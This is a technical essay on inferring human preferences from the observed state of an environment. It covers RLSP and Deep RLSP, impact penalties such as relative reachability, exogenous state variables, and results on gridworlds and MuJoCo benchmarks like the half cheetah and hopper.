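Multiplying the probabilities works badly when one of the models is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Suppose a toast lover would say this with probability 0.9 and eat cake this often with probability 0.001, and the reverse for a cake lover. Someone who prefers pasta might do each with probability 0.05. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.0009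 for cake and 0.0025 for pasta, so the robot's best guess is pasta, which Alice has neither asked for nor eaten.

Another of their examples shows a different weakness of adding the rewards. Alice asks for the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually bought cheap ones. The reward based on her request subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the reward based on her past purchases subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The four available flights cost \$1 for nine hours, \$2 for five, \$6 for two and \$9 for one. The first reward favours the one-hour flight and the second favours the nine-hour flight. Their sum favours the five-hour flight, and a robot that maximises it will book that flight without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to stay uncertain about the trade-off and check with Alice.

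Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, keeps a range of rewards. It simulates agents that follow each of the two original rewards, mixes their trajectories in random proportions, and finds the reward that best explains each mixture. They prove that an agent that plans with any of the resulting rewards, using the same noisy planner as in the simulations, gets at least as much true reward as it would with the worse of the two originals. The guarantee is modest, but they show that no method of this kind can guarantee more.

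In one test, a kitchen already contained a cake. RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost nothing on other food, and a hand-written reward gave 1 for cakes. Six of the seven methods compared, including addition, had the robot bake another cake. Both rewards favored cakes, so the test doesn't show how well the methods handle a chore that conflicts with $s_0$.

### The state as a starting belief

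In his 2020 dissertation, Shah uses a model in which the robot must maximise a reward that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls this kind of model an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant share one reward function but the assistant starts out uncertain about it. The robot has a reason to learn from the state of the room because this helps it serve Alice. It uses what it learns as a prior belief, which it updates as it interacts with her.

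*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a game of this kind, which begins with a joint probability distribution over starting states $s_0$ and rewards. If tidy rooms usually belong to people who like tidiness, the robot learns something about Alice's reward from the room before she acts. It then revises its belief after each of her actions. RLSP's likelihood, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, is one way to specify how the starting state depends on the reward.

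Suppose there are papers all over the floor, and the robot starts out 80% confident that Alice wants them there. She then picks one up and files it. If she would do this with probability 0.02 when she likes the papers on the floor and 0.3 when she doesn't, the robot is now 79% confident that she wants them filed. Its belief about the vase hardly changes, because filing a paper is not evidence about vases. The prior still favors the status quo, but a single action overcame that bias for the papers without weakening the protection of the vase, which no value of $\lambda$ could do.

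For this to work, the robot needs a probability for each possible reward, not just the single best estimate that RLSP returns. The robot also needs a good model of how Alice acts. She may file a paper because she knows the robot is watching, which would make the action stronger evidence than if she thought she was alone.

Recent work on household robots combines the state of a room with other evidence in simpler ways. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to put new objects away in a room that may already contain others, using the current arrangement and earlier observations of the user arranging things. The task is fixed in advance, so the state only has to show where things go, and a preference for the existing arrangement doesn't stop the robot from putting the new objects away.

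In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person change the scene while the robot's planned motion stays the same. Only the moved object changes, so only that object can explain the edit. They show that these edits reveal preferences that a robot cannot learn from corrections to its motion alone. With $s_0$, the robot doesn't observe what the room looked like before or which objects Alice touched. However, Alice has to make the edits, whereas $s_0$ requires nothing from her.

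### Penalties measured against inaction

A designer can also protect the vase without inferring anything about Alice. The two penalties that Shah and colleagues tested in the vase rooms work this way. The deviation penalty lowers the reward as the features move away from their values in $s_0$:

$$R(s) = \theta_{\text{spec}}^{T} f(s) - \lambda\,\lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty, so the robot freezes when $\lambda$ is too high rather than too low.

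The other penalty, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the robot's current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, which in the version that Shah and colleagues used is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of access to all states:

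$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$R(x; y)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $y$. Without discounting, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. A room with four squares and two vases has 16 states, all reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts 8 of them out of reach, a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts 12 out of reach, a penalty of 0.75. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish these cases, because a simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

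Both penalties favour the status quo by design, since a robot that does nothing in a still room is never penalised. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites this property as a reason for measuring side effects against inaction. Using inaction as the baseline does not assume that Alice likes the room as it is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent performs. The penalties would therefore protect a vase in a room that nobody had ever entered, where RLSP would have no evidence that anyone cared about it.

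The deviation and relative reachability penalties both protected the vase, but in apple collection only the RLSP robot harvested apples. The instructed reward there was zero and the deviation penalty could only make the total negative, so the robot with that penalty did nothing.

The apple test shows that RLSP can do something the penalties cannot, but this is a weak criticism of them because they are meant to restrain a robot that already has a task, and this robot had none. A fairer criticism is that they also discourage changes Alice wants. For example, Krakovna and colleagues point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Their agent subtracts $\beta$ times the penalty from its task reward, where $\beta$ is now the weight on the penalty. The designer has to set $\beta$ low enough that the agent will break the eggs but high enough that it won't break the vase.

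So penalties have the same tuning problem as addition. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses it for a generalised form of attainable utility preservation. This related penalty applies to actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other rewards. The method adjusts the penalty's weight during operation instead of fixing it in advance, and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur.

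When a reader argued that impact penalties are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe, Shah replied that he didn't intend RLSP to replace them. RLSP achieves some of the same things, but it aims only to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without asking more of them. If an AI system included RLSP, he said, protection against catastrophe would have to come mainly from the rest of the system. He thought RLSP did have an advantage over the penalties in everyday use, because a robot that knows which changes Alice wants doesn't have to avoid every change. He worried that any weight on a penalty would be either too low to prevent disasters or too high to let the robot be useful, and that a weight in between might fail at both.

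## When the world changes while the agent does nothing

A robot can keep a room as it is by doing nothing only if the room doesn't change by itself. In real rooms, dust settles, batteries run down and it gets dark in the evening. What an observer can learn from these changes depends on whether anyone could have prevented them.

Rolland and colleagues tested an environment where an agent walks on a windy grid. At each step, the agent moves one square in its chosen direction and one more in the direction of the wind, which changes at random. The wind direction is an exogenous component, a part of the state that no action can affect. But the agent can stay in place by stepping against the wind. The wind's push is therefore drift, a change that happens under the no-op and that other actions can counter.

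Behaviour doesn't show whether someone likes, for its own sake, a part of the world that they can't affect. But when the world drifts on its own, a state that would have decayed without attention may be strong evidence that somebody wanted it.

### Parts of the state that no action affects

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define the idea formally. Split the state into a part $x$ and the rest, $e$. The part $x$ is exogenous if

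$$\mathcal{T}(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\, P(e' \mid e, x, a)$$

The next $x$ depends only on the current $x$, but $x$ may influence everything else. In the paper's example of a mobile phone network, the operator can adjust the network's settings but can't control the number of customers, which affects how many of them get a poor connection.

Now add any function $g(x)$ to Alice's reward. Let $G_t(x)$ be the total of $g$ that she can expect from time $t$ until her plan ends, so that $G_t(x) = g(x) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x)\, G_{t+1}(x')$, with $G$ equal to zero after the last step. Working backwards from the end, suppose that the new reward has raised the value of every state at time $t+1$ by $G_{t+1}(x')$. Then

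$$\tilde Q_t(s,a) = r(s) + g(x) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V_{t+1}(s') + G_{t+1}(x')\big] = Q_t(s,a) + G_t(x)$$

because the action has no effect on the distribution of $x'$. Every action in state $s$ gains the same amount, $G_t(x)$, which cancels in the Boltzmann formula. The value of the state also rises by $G_t(x)$, so the same step works at time $t-1$, and so on back to the start. Alice's policy is therefore identical under both rewards.

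The likelihood of an observed state depends on the reward only through Alice's policy, so RLSP assigns both rewards the same likelihood. This is true for any observed state, any starting state and any length of time Alice has been acting. Dietterich and colleagues prove a corresponding result for an agent that never makes mistakes, showing that any policy that is optimal without $g$ is also optimal with it.

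This is a case of potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with a finite horizon, the potential can change over time as long as it is zero after the last step, and $G_t$ is such a potential. Assuming a state-only reward doesn't help. The condition that Kang and Cao and colleagues give for identifying such a reward fails if $x$ can take two or more values, because any function of $x$ alone has the same expected next value under every action.

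The failure occurs, for example, when a toy train runs around a loop of eight positions and nobody can stop it. The train moves to the same next position whatever Alice does, so the map of linked states has no link between states in which the train is in different positions. The finite-horizon result of Cao and colleagues doesn't apply either, because every return to the starting state takes a multiple of eight steps.

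Observing Alice in other environments can't remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that with an exogenous component, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even if the component evolves differently in each expert's environment. The reason is that in each environment $i$, we can take as the potential the discounted total of $g$ still to come:

$$\Phi_i(x) = g(x) + \gamma_i \sum_{x'} P_i(x' \mid x)\, \Phi_i(x')$$

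Shaping with $\Phi_i$ then adds exactly $g(x)$ to the reward in every environment, so all the experts behave as before.

An observer can still learn how an exogenous component interacts with things Alice controls. Suppose the landlord controls the heating in her flat, and she puts on a jumper whenever it is cold. Her behaviour shows that a jumper is worth more to her in the cold than in the warm. It doesn't show whether she would rather be warm without a jumper or cold with one, because adding a bonus to her reward for either temperature would not change when she wears it.

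In the windy grid, Rolland and colleagues found that observing up to four experts under different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity in the reward, but adding more experts did not reduce it further. Any reward that fitted those four also gave an optimal policy under other wind distributions. The remaining ambiguity was harmless because the new agent's actions did not affect the wind either.

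The ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot can affect something that Alice could not. If the robot can reach the boiler, it can control the temperature of her flat. The evidence doesn't change the robot's prior estimate of her weight on temperature, so if that prior is centred on zero, the robot will treat warmth as having no value. If told to reduce the heating bill, it may turn the boiler off.

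The choice of features can hide this problem. In Rolland and colleagues' experiment on an investing firm, no weighted sum of the three features depends on productivity alone, so the feature list already ruled out the possibility that the firm valued productivity for its own sake. Leaving temperature off a household robot's feature list would also remove the ambiguity, but only by assuming that Alice doesn't care about temperature.

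### The toy train, quasars and the air

Shah and colleagues add a toy train to one of their rooms with a vase. The train moves by itself along a fixed track and breaks if someone steps on it. The features include whether the train is broken and each position it could occupy. As before, the instruction rewards only being at the purple door, while the true reward also penalises broken vases and trains.

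RLSP inferred negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, and no weight on any position of the train. Shah and colleagues explain that a preference about the train's position would not help explain $s_0$. The RLSP robot then walked to the door without damaging anything. With a uniform prior over starting states, the weight on broken trains became slightly more negative, possibly because Alice would have had more chances to step on the train if she had started near the track.

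With the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train at once to keep its position the same. A rough calculation for the loop of eight positions, using a plan of 20 steps and a Euclidean norm, shows how this can reduce the total penalty. A train that has moved on differs from $s_0$ in two position features, which adds $1.41\lambda$ per step. The intact train is back at its original position on only two of the 20 steps, so the total is about $25.5\lambda$. If the robot can break the train before it leaves that position, only the "broken" feature differs, and the total is $20\lambda$.

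Relative reachability avoided this because the train also moves in the inaction baseline, so letting it run incurs no penalty. The method does penalize breaking the train, which is irreversible.

This train's position is exogenous only while the train is intact. Alice could have fixed the train at a position she liked by breaking it there, so her leaving it alone is some evidence that she had no strong wish for a particular position, or that she cared more about not breaking it. If the train were unbreakable, there would be no such evidence, and the estimated weights on its positions would still be zero, but only because the prior was centred at zero.

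Quasars are a clearer case because nobody can affect them. People may find them beautiful or be indifferent to them, and an observer can't tell which from the state of the universe.

The atmosphere is harder to classify. A household barely affects the amount of oxygen in the air, so a robot in the house has almost no evidence that Alice wants to breathe. But people add carbon dioxide to the air when they heat their homes and travel. If the features include carbon dioxide but not warmth or travel, an observer could wrongly conclude that people want more of the gas, when it is only a by-product of what they want.

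### Tilting the line

In the earlier example of three positions, A, B and C, Alice steps from A to B, and a robot can keep her final state by doing nothing. If the line is tilted so that A is at the bottom, Alice slides one step left when she does nothing, stays in place when she pushes, and moves one step right when she pushes harder. Walls still stop her at the ends.

From every position, Alice can still move left, stay or move right, as on the level line, but the actions that produce these moves have changed. Under a state-only reward, the Boltzmann formula doesn't depend on which action produces which move, so seeing Alice at B after one step leads to the same estimate as before. With a separate weight for each position, the weights are still −0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C.

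The robot visits the same positions but its effort differs, because it has to push at every step to stay at B. If it does nothing, it slides to A, the worst position, and stays there. Over the next ten steps it would collect −4.5, instead of the 4.5 it could collect by pushing.

Tilting the line therefore removes the preference for inaction but not the preference for the observed state. A state is holdable if some available action keeps it unchanged. The earlier argument for doing nothing applies to whichever action holds $s_0$, which is the no-op on the level line and a push on the tilted one.

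The tilt does matter if effort is part of Alice's reward. Suppose each push lowers her reward by 0.5 and each harder push lowers it by 1, and the observer knows this. An indifferent Alice would then climb from A to B only 19% of the time instead of 33%, because staying at the bottom takes less effort. Finding her at B is therefore stronger evidence that she likes it there, and the estimated weight rises from 0.45 to 0.58. The state-only reward that Shah and colleagues use has no term for effort, so their method doesn't use this extra evidence.

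### Batteries

In another test by Shah and colleagues, a robot has to act to keep something as it was. They removed the vases and carpets from the train room, made the train unbreakable and added two batteries. The train stops working after ten steps without a new battery, and no more batteries are supplied once these two are used. When the robot arrives, the train is running and one battery is gone. Alice's true reward is for the train to be running and the robot to be at the purple door.

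The charge runs down if nobody acts, and a new battery restores it. The instruction matches Alice's true reward in the easy version and mentions only the door in the hard version. The table compares the four methods on these tasks and on the toy train.

| Method | Toy train | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Deviation penalty | fails | succeeds if the penalty's weight is small | fails |
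| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty's weight is small | fails |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Both penalties fail in the hard version because they treat battery use as a side effect. The inaction baseline, which helped relative reachability with the moving train, works against what Alice wants here. If the robot had done nothing, the train would have stopped, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to keep it running.

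RLSP inferred that Alice wants a working train and that she doesn't want batteries. The robot picked up the remaining battery, went to the purple door and stayed there except to deliver the battery to the train. Its success in the hard version shows that a reward inferred from $s_0$ can lead a robot to do useful work without being told to, if the state needs maintenance. In apple collection the robot extended a change that Alice had begun, whereas here it renewed the train's power before it ran out.

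However, Shah and colleagues point out that disliking batteries is nearly indistinguishable from liking working trains in this environment. The only way to get rid of a battery was to put it in the train, so either preference would lead to the delivery. If the room also had a bin, a robot with a strong enough dislike of batteries might throw the last one away.

The evidence about charge also depends on what the robot assumes about the past. The train's state implied that Alice had inserted the battery two steps before the robot arrived. With a uniform prior over starting states, RLSP's inference included pasts in which the train began with very little charge and Alice let it stop even though she could have supplied a battery sooner. As a result, the train losing charge received a small positive weight, but the robot still delivered the battery in both versions.

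Assuming that Alice had been acting for 100 steps hurt the robot's performance more. Under that assumption, she would have waited until step 98 to insert the battery, and no reward fits that behavior particularly well.

### How dynamics set the strength of the evidence

A running train and an intact vase are both evidence of what Alice wants, but one may be much stronger evidence than the other. To compare such evidence, suppose Alice acts for 20 steps and has ten actions to choose from at each step. If she were indifferent, she would pick each action equally often. A failure at any step is permanent, and the robot arrives to find that none has happened.

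No reward can make this outcome more probable than 1. Compared with indifference, a preference can therefore raise the log-likelihood by at most

$$-\ln p(s_0 \mid \text{indifferent}) = 20 \ln \frac{1}{q}$$

where $q$ is the share of actions that avoid failure. The unit is the nat. One nat of evidence for a preference means that the preference makes the observation $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as indifference does.

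| Observation | Share of actions that avoid failure | Probability if Alice is indifferent | Most evidence for a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intact vase that one action in ten breaks | 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.1 nats |
| An upright pole that one action in ten keeps upright | 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | 46 nats |
| An outcome that is certain whatever she does | 1 | 1 | 0 nats |

Seeing the vase intact can favour a preference by a factor of about 8, while seeing the pole upright can favour one by a factor of $10^{20}$, because keeping it upright required the right action 20 times in a row. The pole drifts and falls unless Alice keeps correcting it, whereas the vase survives most of what she might do, including nothing.

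The estimated weights differ much less than the evidence does. With a prior of standard deviation 1, RLSP's model gives a penalty of 0.51 per step for a broken vase and 2.6 for a fallen pole. The prior makes extreme weights improbable, and once a penalty is large enough to explain an upright pole, increasing it adds little to the likelihood.

The figures also depend on the failure being permanent. Suppose one action in ten stands the pole up again from any position, and the other nine leave it lying down. Then only Alice's last action matters. If she were indifferent, she would leave the pole upright 10% of the time, so the bound is 2.3 nats whether she has been there for 20 steps or 2,000. Similarly, if a desk takes only a minute to clear, finding it tidy can show that someone tidied it recently, but not that someone kept it tidy all year.

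Sometimes no reward can come close to the bound. If an unstoppable train runs around eight positions and the robot doesn't know where it started, each position has a probability of 1/8. The formula gives 2.1 nats, as it did for the vase, but the train's position is no evidence about the reward because its probability is 1/8 under every reward. An improbable state is evidence about Alice only if her actions could have changed its probability.

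RLSP's assumption that an indifferent person picks actions at random is more debatable. Someone who didn't care about the pole would more likely sit down than wave her arms. Suppose an indifferent Alice does nothing on 90% of steps and otherwise picks at random from the ten actions. She then breaks the vase with probability 0.01 per step, so it survives 82% of the time and can provide at most 0.2 nats of evidence. She keeps the pole upright with probability 0.01 per step, which raises the most evidence the pole can provide to 92 nats. RLSP's assumption therefore probably overstates the evidence from things that survive neglect and understates the evidence from things that need constant care.

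### The dusty vase

A robot that ignores how the world changes on its own can mistake neglect for a preference. Suppose a vase gains one layer of dust at each step unless Alice wipes it, and wiping is one of her ten actions. After 20 steps, the vase has 20 layers. The robot can conclude only that she never wiped it, which would happen 12% of the time if she picked actions at random. The dust provides at most 2.1 nats of evidence that she wants it there, and only 0.2 if an indifferent Alice mostly does nothing.

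Now suppose the robot doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It believes that a layer appears only when Alice chooses the one action, out of her ten, that adds it. It calculates that an indifferent Alice would choose this action 20 times in a row with probability $10^{-20}$, so the bound on the evidence rises to 46 nats. Alice only neglected to dust the vase, but she now appears to have worked hard to make it dusty, and a robot that maximises the inferred reward will not clean it.

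A robot that ignores drift makes a different error when the vase is clean. It may still infer that Alice dislikes dust, since she added none, but it will plan to do nothing because it expects the vase to stay clean. A robot that knows dust settles over time can infer that Alice wiped the vase recently and that keeping it clean will take more wiping.

The robot could learn about drift by watching an empty room, but to learn which changes someone could have countered, it needs to see what happens under different actions. Dietterich and colleagues describe a way to search for exogenous components of the state in transitions recorded under exploratory policies. Their method looks for the largest part of the state, measured by variance, whose next value is almost independent of the action and the rest of the state, given its current value. They developed it to speed up reinforcement learning,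 because exogenous rewards add noise that hides the effects of an agent's actions.

A household robot could use the same test to decide which features contain no information about Alice. But the result would depend on the actions in its data. If nobody had ever stepped on the breakable train, the train's position would look exogenous, even though Alice could have changed it. The robot also needs to know what Alice could do, which may differ from what it can do.

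### States that no action can hold

An agent cannot stay in some states, whatever it does. A person in the middle of a leap has a height and a speed, and gravity changes her speed however she moves her limbs. Her path through the air is not exogenous, though, because she chose when and how hard to jump. If a robot infers that this mid-air state has the highest reward, no action, including doing nothing, will keep it there, so the best it can do is return to that state.

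Suppose the mid-air state is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0, and that a robot with a similar body can land, jump and reach the same state every four steps. Starting in the air, it collects 5 over 20 steps if it hops continually, but only the initial 1 if it lands and stands still. The preference for the observed state has become a preference for constant movement, although the reward depends on movement only through the speed recorded in that state.

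This depends on how the reward extends to other states. If the features include height, standing on a box may also be rewarded. Hopping gives an average reward of 0.25 per step, so if standing on the box gives 0.3, the robot does better in the long run by climbing onto it and staying there. In a deterministic world, the robot should compare the average rewards of the loops it can repeat, where staying in one state counts as a loop of length one.

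The robot may also be unable to return to the state it observed. Suppose it arrives during dinner and finds a candle that is lit and half burnt. It can't keep both properties, because a lit candle gets shorter. The robot lets the candle burn if the inferred reward gives more weight to the flame, but if the reward gives more weight to the length, it blows the candle out and leaves Alice without light for her dinner.

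## Learning from the states of simulated legged robots

A running cheetah cannot stay in one state of its stride, but unlike the candle, it can return to that state a stride later. Lindner and colleagues tested whether Deep RLSP could learn from a single snapshot what such a body was doing. They gave it states of simulated robots that were running, hopping or balancing, all of which require the robot to keep acting.

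### What zero torque does to a moving body

The cheetah belongs to a standard set of benchmarks that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the current version, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts. Each action lasts 0.05 seconds and sets six torques, at the front and back thighs, shins and feet. The no-op sets all six to zero.

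If the cheetah takes the no-op in mid-leap, gravity adds 0.49 metres per second to its downward speed at each step, as it would whatever torques the cheetah applied. If it takes the no-op with a foot on the ground, its legs stop supporting it, its body sinks to the ground and friction brings it to a halt. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a body sliding at 13 metres per second stops in 3.3 seconds.

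Balancing fails for a different reason. The simplest benchmark is a pole on a cart, which the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* counts as upright while it leans less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. An exactly vertical pole at rest would stay there if undisturbed, but any lean grows. A uniform one-metre pole on a fixed base, starting from rest with a lean of 0.01 radians, passes the 0.2-radian limit in just under a second.

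The cart can't hold a leaning pole still either. To keep a lean of 0.1 radians from growing, the cart has to accelerate at about 1 metre per second squared, so its speed, which is part of the state, keeps changing. A robot can keep the pole close to vertical only by correcting it repeatedly.

Zero torque does preserve the state of a cheetah that has collapsed and stopped moving. If a robot observed that state and inferred that the state had the highest reward, the earlier argument for doing nothing would apply to the cheetah as well as to the vase.

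### Whether the state includes position

Suppose a simulated cheetah robot is rewarded for staying close to an observed state in which it is sprinting, 200 metres from where it started. If the state includes its distance from the start, sprinting soon takes the robot away from the observed state. If the state leaves out that distance, the robot passes through nearly the same states on every stride, so it stays close to them by continuing to run.

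By default, the benchmark omits the cheetah's horizontal position from the state, which consists of 17 numbers: the cheetah's height, seven angles and nine velocities, including its forward speed. Lindner and colleagues used an older version from the OpenAI Gym library. According to its documentation, Gym's *Half Cheetah*, that version also omits the horizontal position, which the benchmark uses to calculate the reward. The Farama Foundation adds that the omission can encourage policies that behave the same way everywhere.

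On flat ground this description is still Markov, because the next stride doesn't depend on how far the cheetah has already run. But because the description omits that distance, a cheetah running towards food 100 metres away has the same 17 numbers in mid-stride as one that likes running. A reward that depends only on those numbers can represent only the liking for running.

The benchmark's own reward depends almost entirely on the state. It is the cheetah's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, a penalty of at most 0.6 per step. The policy that supplied the forward-running states earned 13,236 over a 1,000-step episode, or about 13 per step, so leaving out the torque penalty would change its reward by less than 5%.

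### How Deep RLSP simulates the past

The original RLSP sums over every state and action, which is impossible when joint angles and torques are continuous. Deep RLSP samples some of the possible pasts instead, by starting from $s_0$ and working backwards. This requires several models, which Lindner and colleagues trained as neural networks:

- An encoder turns each state into 30 features. It is one half of an autoencoder, whose other half learns to reconstruct the states from the features. Both halves learn from 100 runs of a policy that acts at random.
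- A backward dynamics model takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the state before. It learns from 1,000 random runs.
- A forward policy pursues the current estimate of the reward. It comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness, so it approximates a Boltzmann-rational agent.
- A backward policy takes a state and predicts which action the forward policy took to get there.

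The simulator itself provides the forward dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of the 30 features, and the algorithm starts with random weights.

To improve the weights, Deep RLSP first simulates backwards from $s_0$. The backward policy proposes the last action, the backward dynamics model proposes the state before it, and the two alternate for $T$ steps. The algorithm then goes to the earliest state of each simulated past and runs the forward policy from there for $T$ steps. The estimated gradient is the difference between the average feature totals:

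$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s'_t)\Big]$$

Suppose that forward speed is the only feature, $T = 2$, and the cheetah is running at 5.0 metres per second in $s_0$. A simulated past might have speeds of 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0, which add up to 14.4. If the current policy starts at 4.6 and slows to 3.5 and then 2.5, its total is 10.6. The gradient is 14.4 − 10.6 = 3.8, so the weight on speed goes up. If the policy instead accelerates to 5.5 and then 6.5, its total is 16.6 and the weight goes down. The gradient is close to zero when the policy runs about as fast as the cheetah does in the simulated past.

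Lindner and colleagues used 200 backward and 200 forward simulations for each update. They started with one-step simulations ($T = 1$) and gradually lengthened them to ten steps ($T = 10$), which they found crucial for performance. Errors in the backward dynamics model build up with each step, and simulations of up to 30 steps gave worse results. For the cheetah, ten steps are half a second, so the algorithm simulates only the half-second before a snapshot of a sprint.

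Friction and contact probably make these errors harder to avoid. A simulated cheetah lying still could have come to rest from many speeds, and its present state doesn't show which. Lindner and colleagues tried a backward dynamics model that could predict several possible earlier states, but it didn't improve the results. They suspect the simulator is almost deterministic in both directions.

Their estimate also drops the term that corrects for luck, which Shah and colleagues included because luck doesn't average out over a single observed state. Dropping it could matter when Alice squeezes past a vase, but it matters much less in a nearly deterministic simulator, where the same torques almost always have the same effect.

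The backward models also learn from varied data instead of from trajectories that begin at a known start and last exactly $T$ steps. This makes the choice of $T$ less critical than in RLSP, but it also makes the algorithm ignore any information about where the agent started.

### A past in which nothing happened

Deep RLSP ignores where the agent started, so it could have settled on the explanation described earlier, that the agent did nothing and was in $s_0$ all along. This was not a problem in Lindner and colleagues' experiments, but they still tested a safeguard that gives more weight to a simulated past if its earliest state resembles a plausible starting state. The safeguard made no difference in the gridworlds. From one observed state, the forward-running cheetah scored 4,833 with the safeguard and 4,591 without it.

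For a running cheetah, physics may rule out the do-nothing explanation. A body moving at 5 metres per second in $s_0$ was in a different pose one step earlier, so an accurate backward dynamics model can't keep it in $s_0$. But this can't fully explain why the problem never appeared, because it was also absent from the gridworlds, where a robot can stand still next to an intact vase indefinitely.

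### Scores from one observed state

To test Deep RLSP, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy with SAC on each benchmark's true reward and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from those states, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward for much longer than during the inference. They scored this new policy on the true reward, which Deep RLSP had not been given.

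The experiments compared Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures, which rewards similarity to the observed state without simulating a past. They also compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. For every state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL received the state, the expert's action and the next state. The table gives the results for one observed state, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

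| Task | Original policy | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, episode ends after a fall | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, penalty after a fall | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

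With one observed state, Deep RLSP got the cheetah to run in the right direction, scoring 35% of the original policy's score forwards and 43% backwards. With ten states, the forward score rose to 6,917 and its standard error fell from 2,073 to 421. Fifty states gave no further improvement.

The pole's average of 303 comes from one run that scored about 900 and two that scored about 4. Scores can't be negative on this task, so no other combination would give that average with a standard error of 299. Ten and fifty observed states also each produced one success and two failures. With the safeguard from the previous section, two of the three runs succeeded with ten states and none did with fifty, though three seeds can show little.

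Under random actions, the pole falls so quickly that the backward dynamics model never learns what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and colleagues therefore added runs of an expert balancing the pole to the training data, but they still inferred the reward from the sampled states alone.

### Similarity to a moving state

AverageFeatures scored higher than Deep RLSP on the forward cheetah, but the errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. On the backward cheetah, AverageFeatures reached 93% of the original policy's score. Lindner and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that a single state specifies running forwards or backwards very well.

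This is largely because the benchmark's state includes velocities. A photograph of a cheetah in mid-stride could show a run, a stumble or a leap in either direction. The state also gives the cheetah's speed and direction, and a robot can keep a high forward speed only by running. A preference for the observed state therefore makes the cheetah move, whereas in Alice's room it makes the robot stand still.

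However, AverageFeatures doesn't rate the observed state highest. Its weights are the features of $s_0$, scaled to a total length of 1:

$$\theta = \frac{f(s_0)}{\lVert f(s_0) \rVert}$$

Suppose the two features, speed and height, have values 4 and 3 in $s_0$. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.6, and $s_0$ gets a reward of 5. A state with the same height and twice the speed gets 8.2. As with the apples in the basket, a linear reward is higher for states with more of whatever was in the observed state. This suits the cheetah, since the true reward is for running as fast as possible, and may be why AverageFeatures did better than a method designed to match the observed speed.

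Scaling the features to length 1 would be a serious handicap for the pole. If the features were the raw numbers in the state, a nearly vertical pole at rest would have values close to zero for its lean and both velocities. Scaling these up could turn a lean of 0.01 radians to the right into a strong reward for leaning right. The learned features are more complicated, but a similar effect may explain the score of 6.

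The gridworlds provide a clearer case. AverageFeatures broke the vase because its feature counted broken vases, and the count was zero, so the feature got a weight of zero. Lindner and colleagues note that AverageFeatures would probably have protected the vase if the feature had counted unbroken ones. AverageFeatures also learned that batteries should not be used up, because a battery was still there in $s_0$. Deep RLSP got both rooms right with the same features because it took into account what Alice must have done.

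Another variant, Waypoints, rewards similarity to the best-matching observed state. It can't benefit from the averaging, and with ten states it scored −10 on the forward cheetah, while AverageFeatures scored 6,245. Rewarding similarity can evidently make a simulated body run, but whether it does can depend on small changes in how similarity is measured.

### The hopper that scored by standing

The hopper is a one-legged robot that is supposed to jump forwards. According to Gym, it earns a reward for its forward speed plus an "alive" bonus. The Farama Foundation documents that the episode ends when the robot's torso tilts more than 0.2 radians or drops to a height of 0.7, among other cases.

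Under these rules, GAIL scored 991 and Deep RLSP only 68. But in videos, the Deep RLSP hopper jumped and then fell over, which ended the episode, while the GAIL hopper stood still or fell slowly. The usual bonus is 1 per step, so a hopper that stands for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 without going anywhere.

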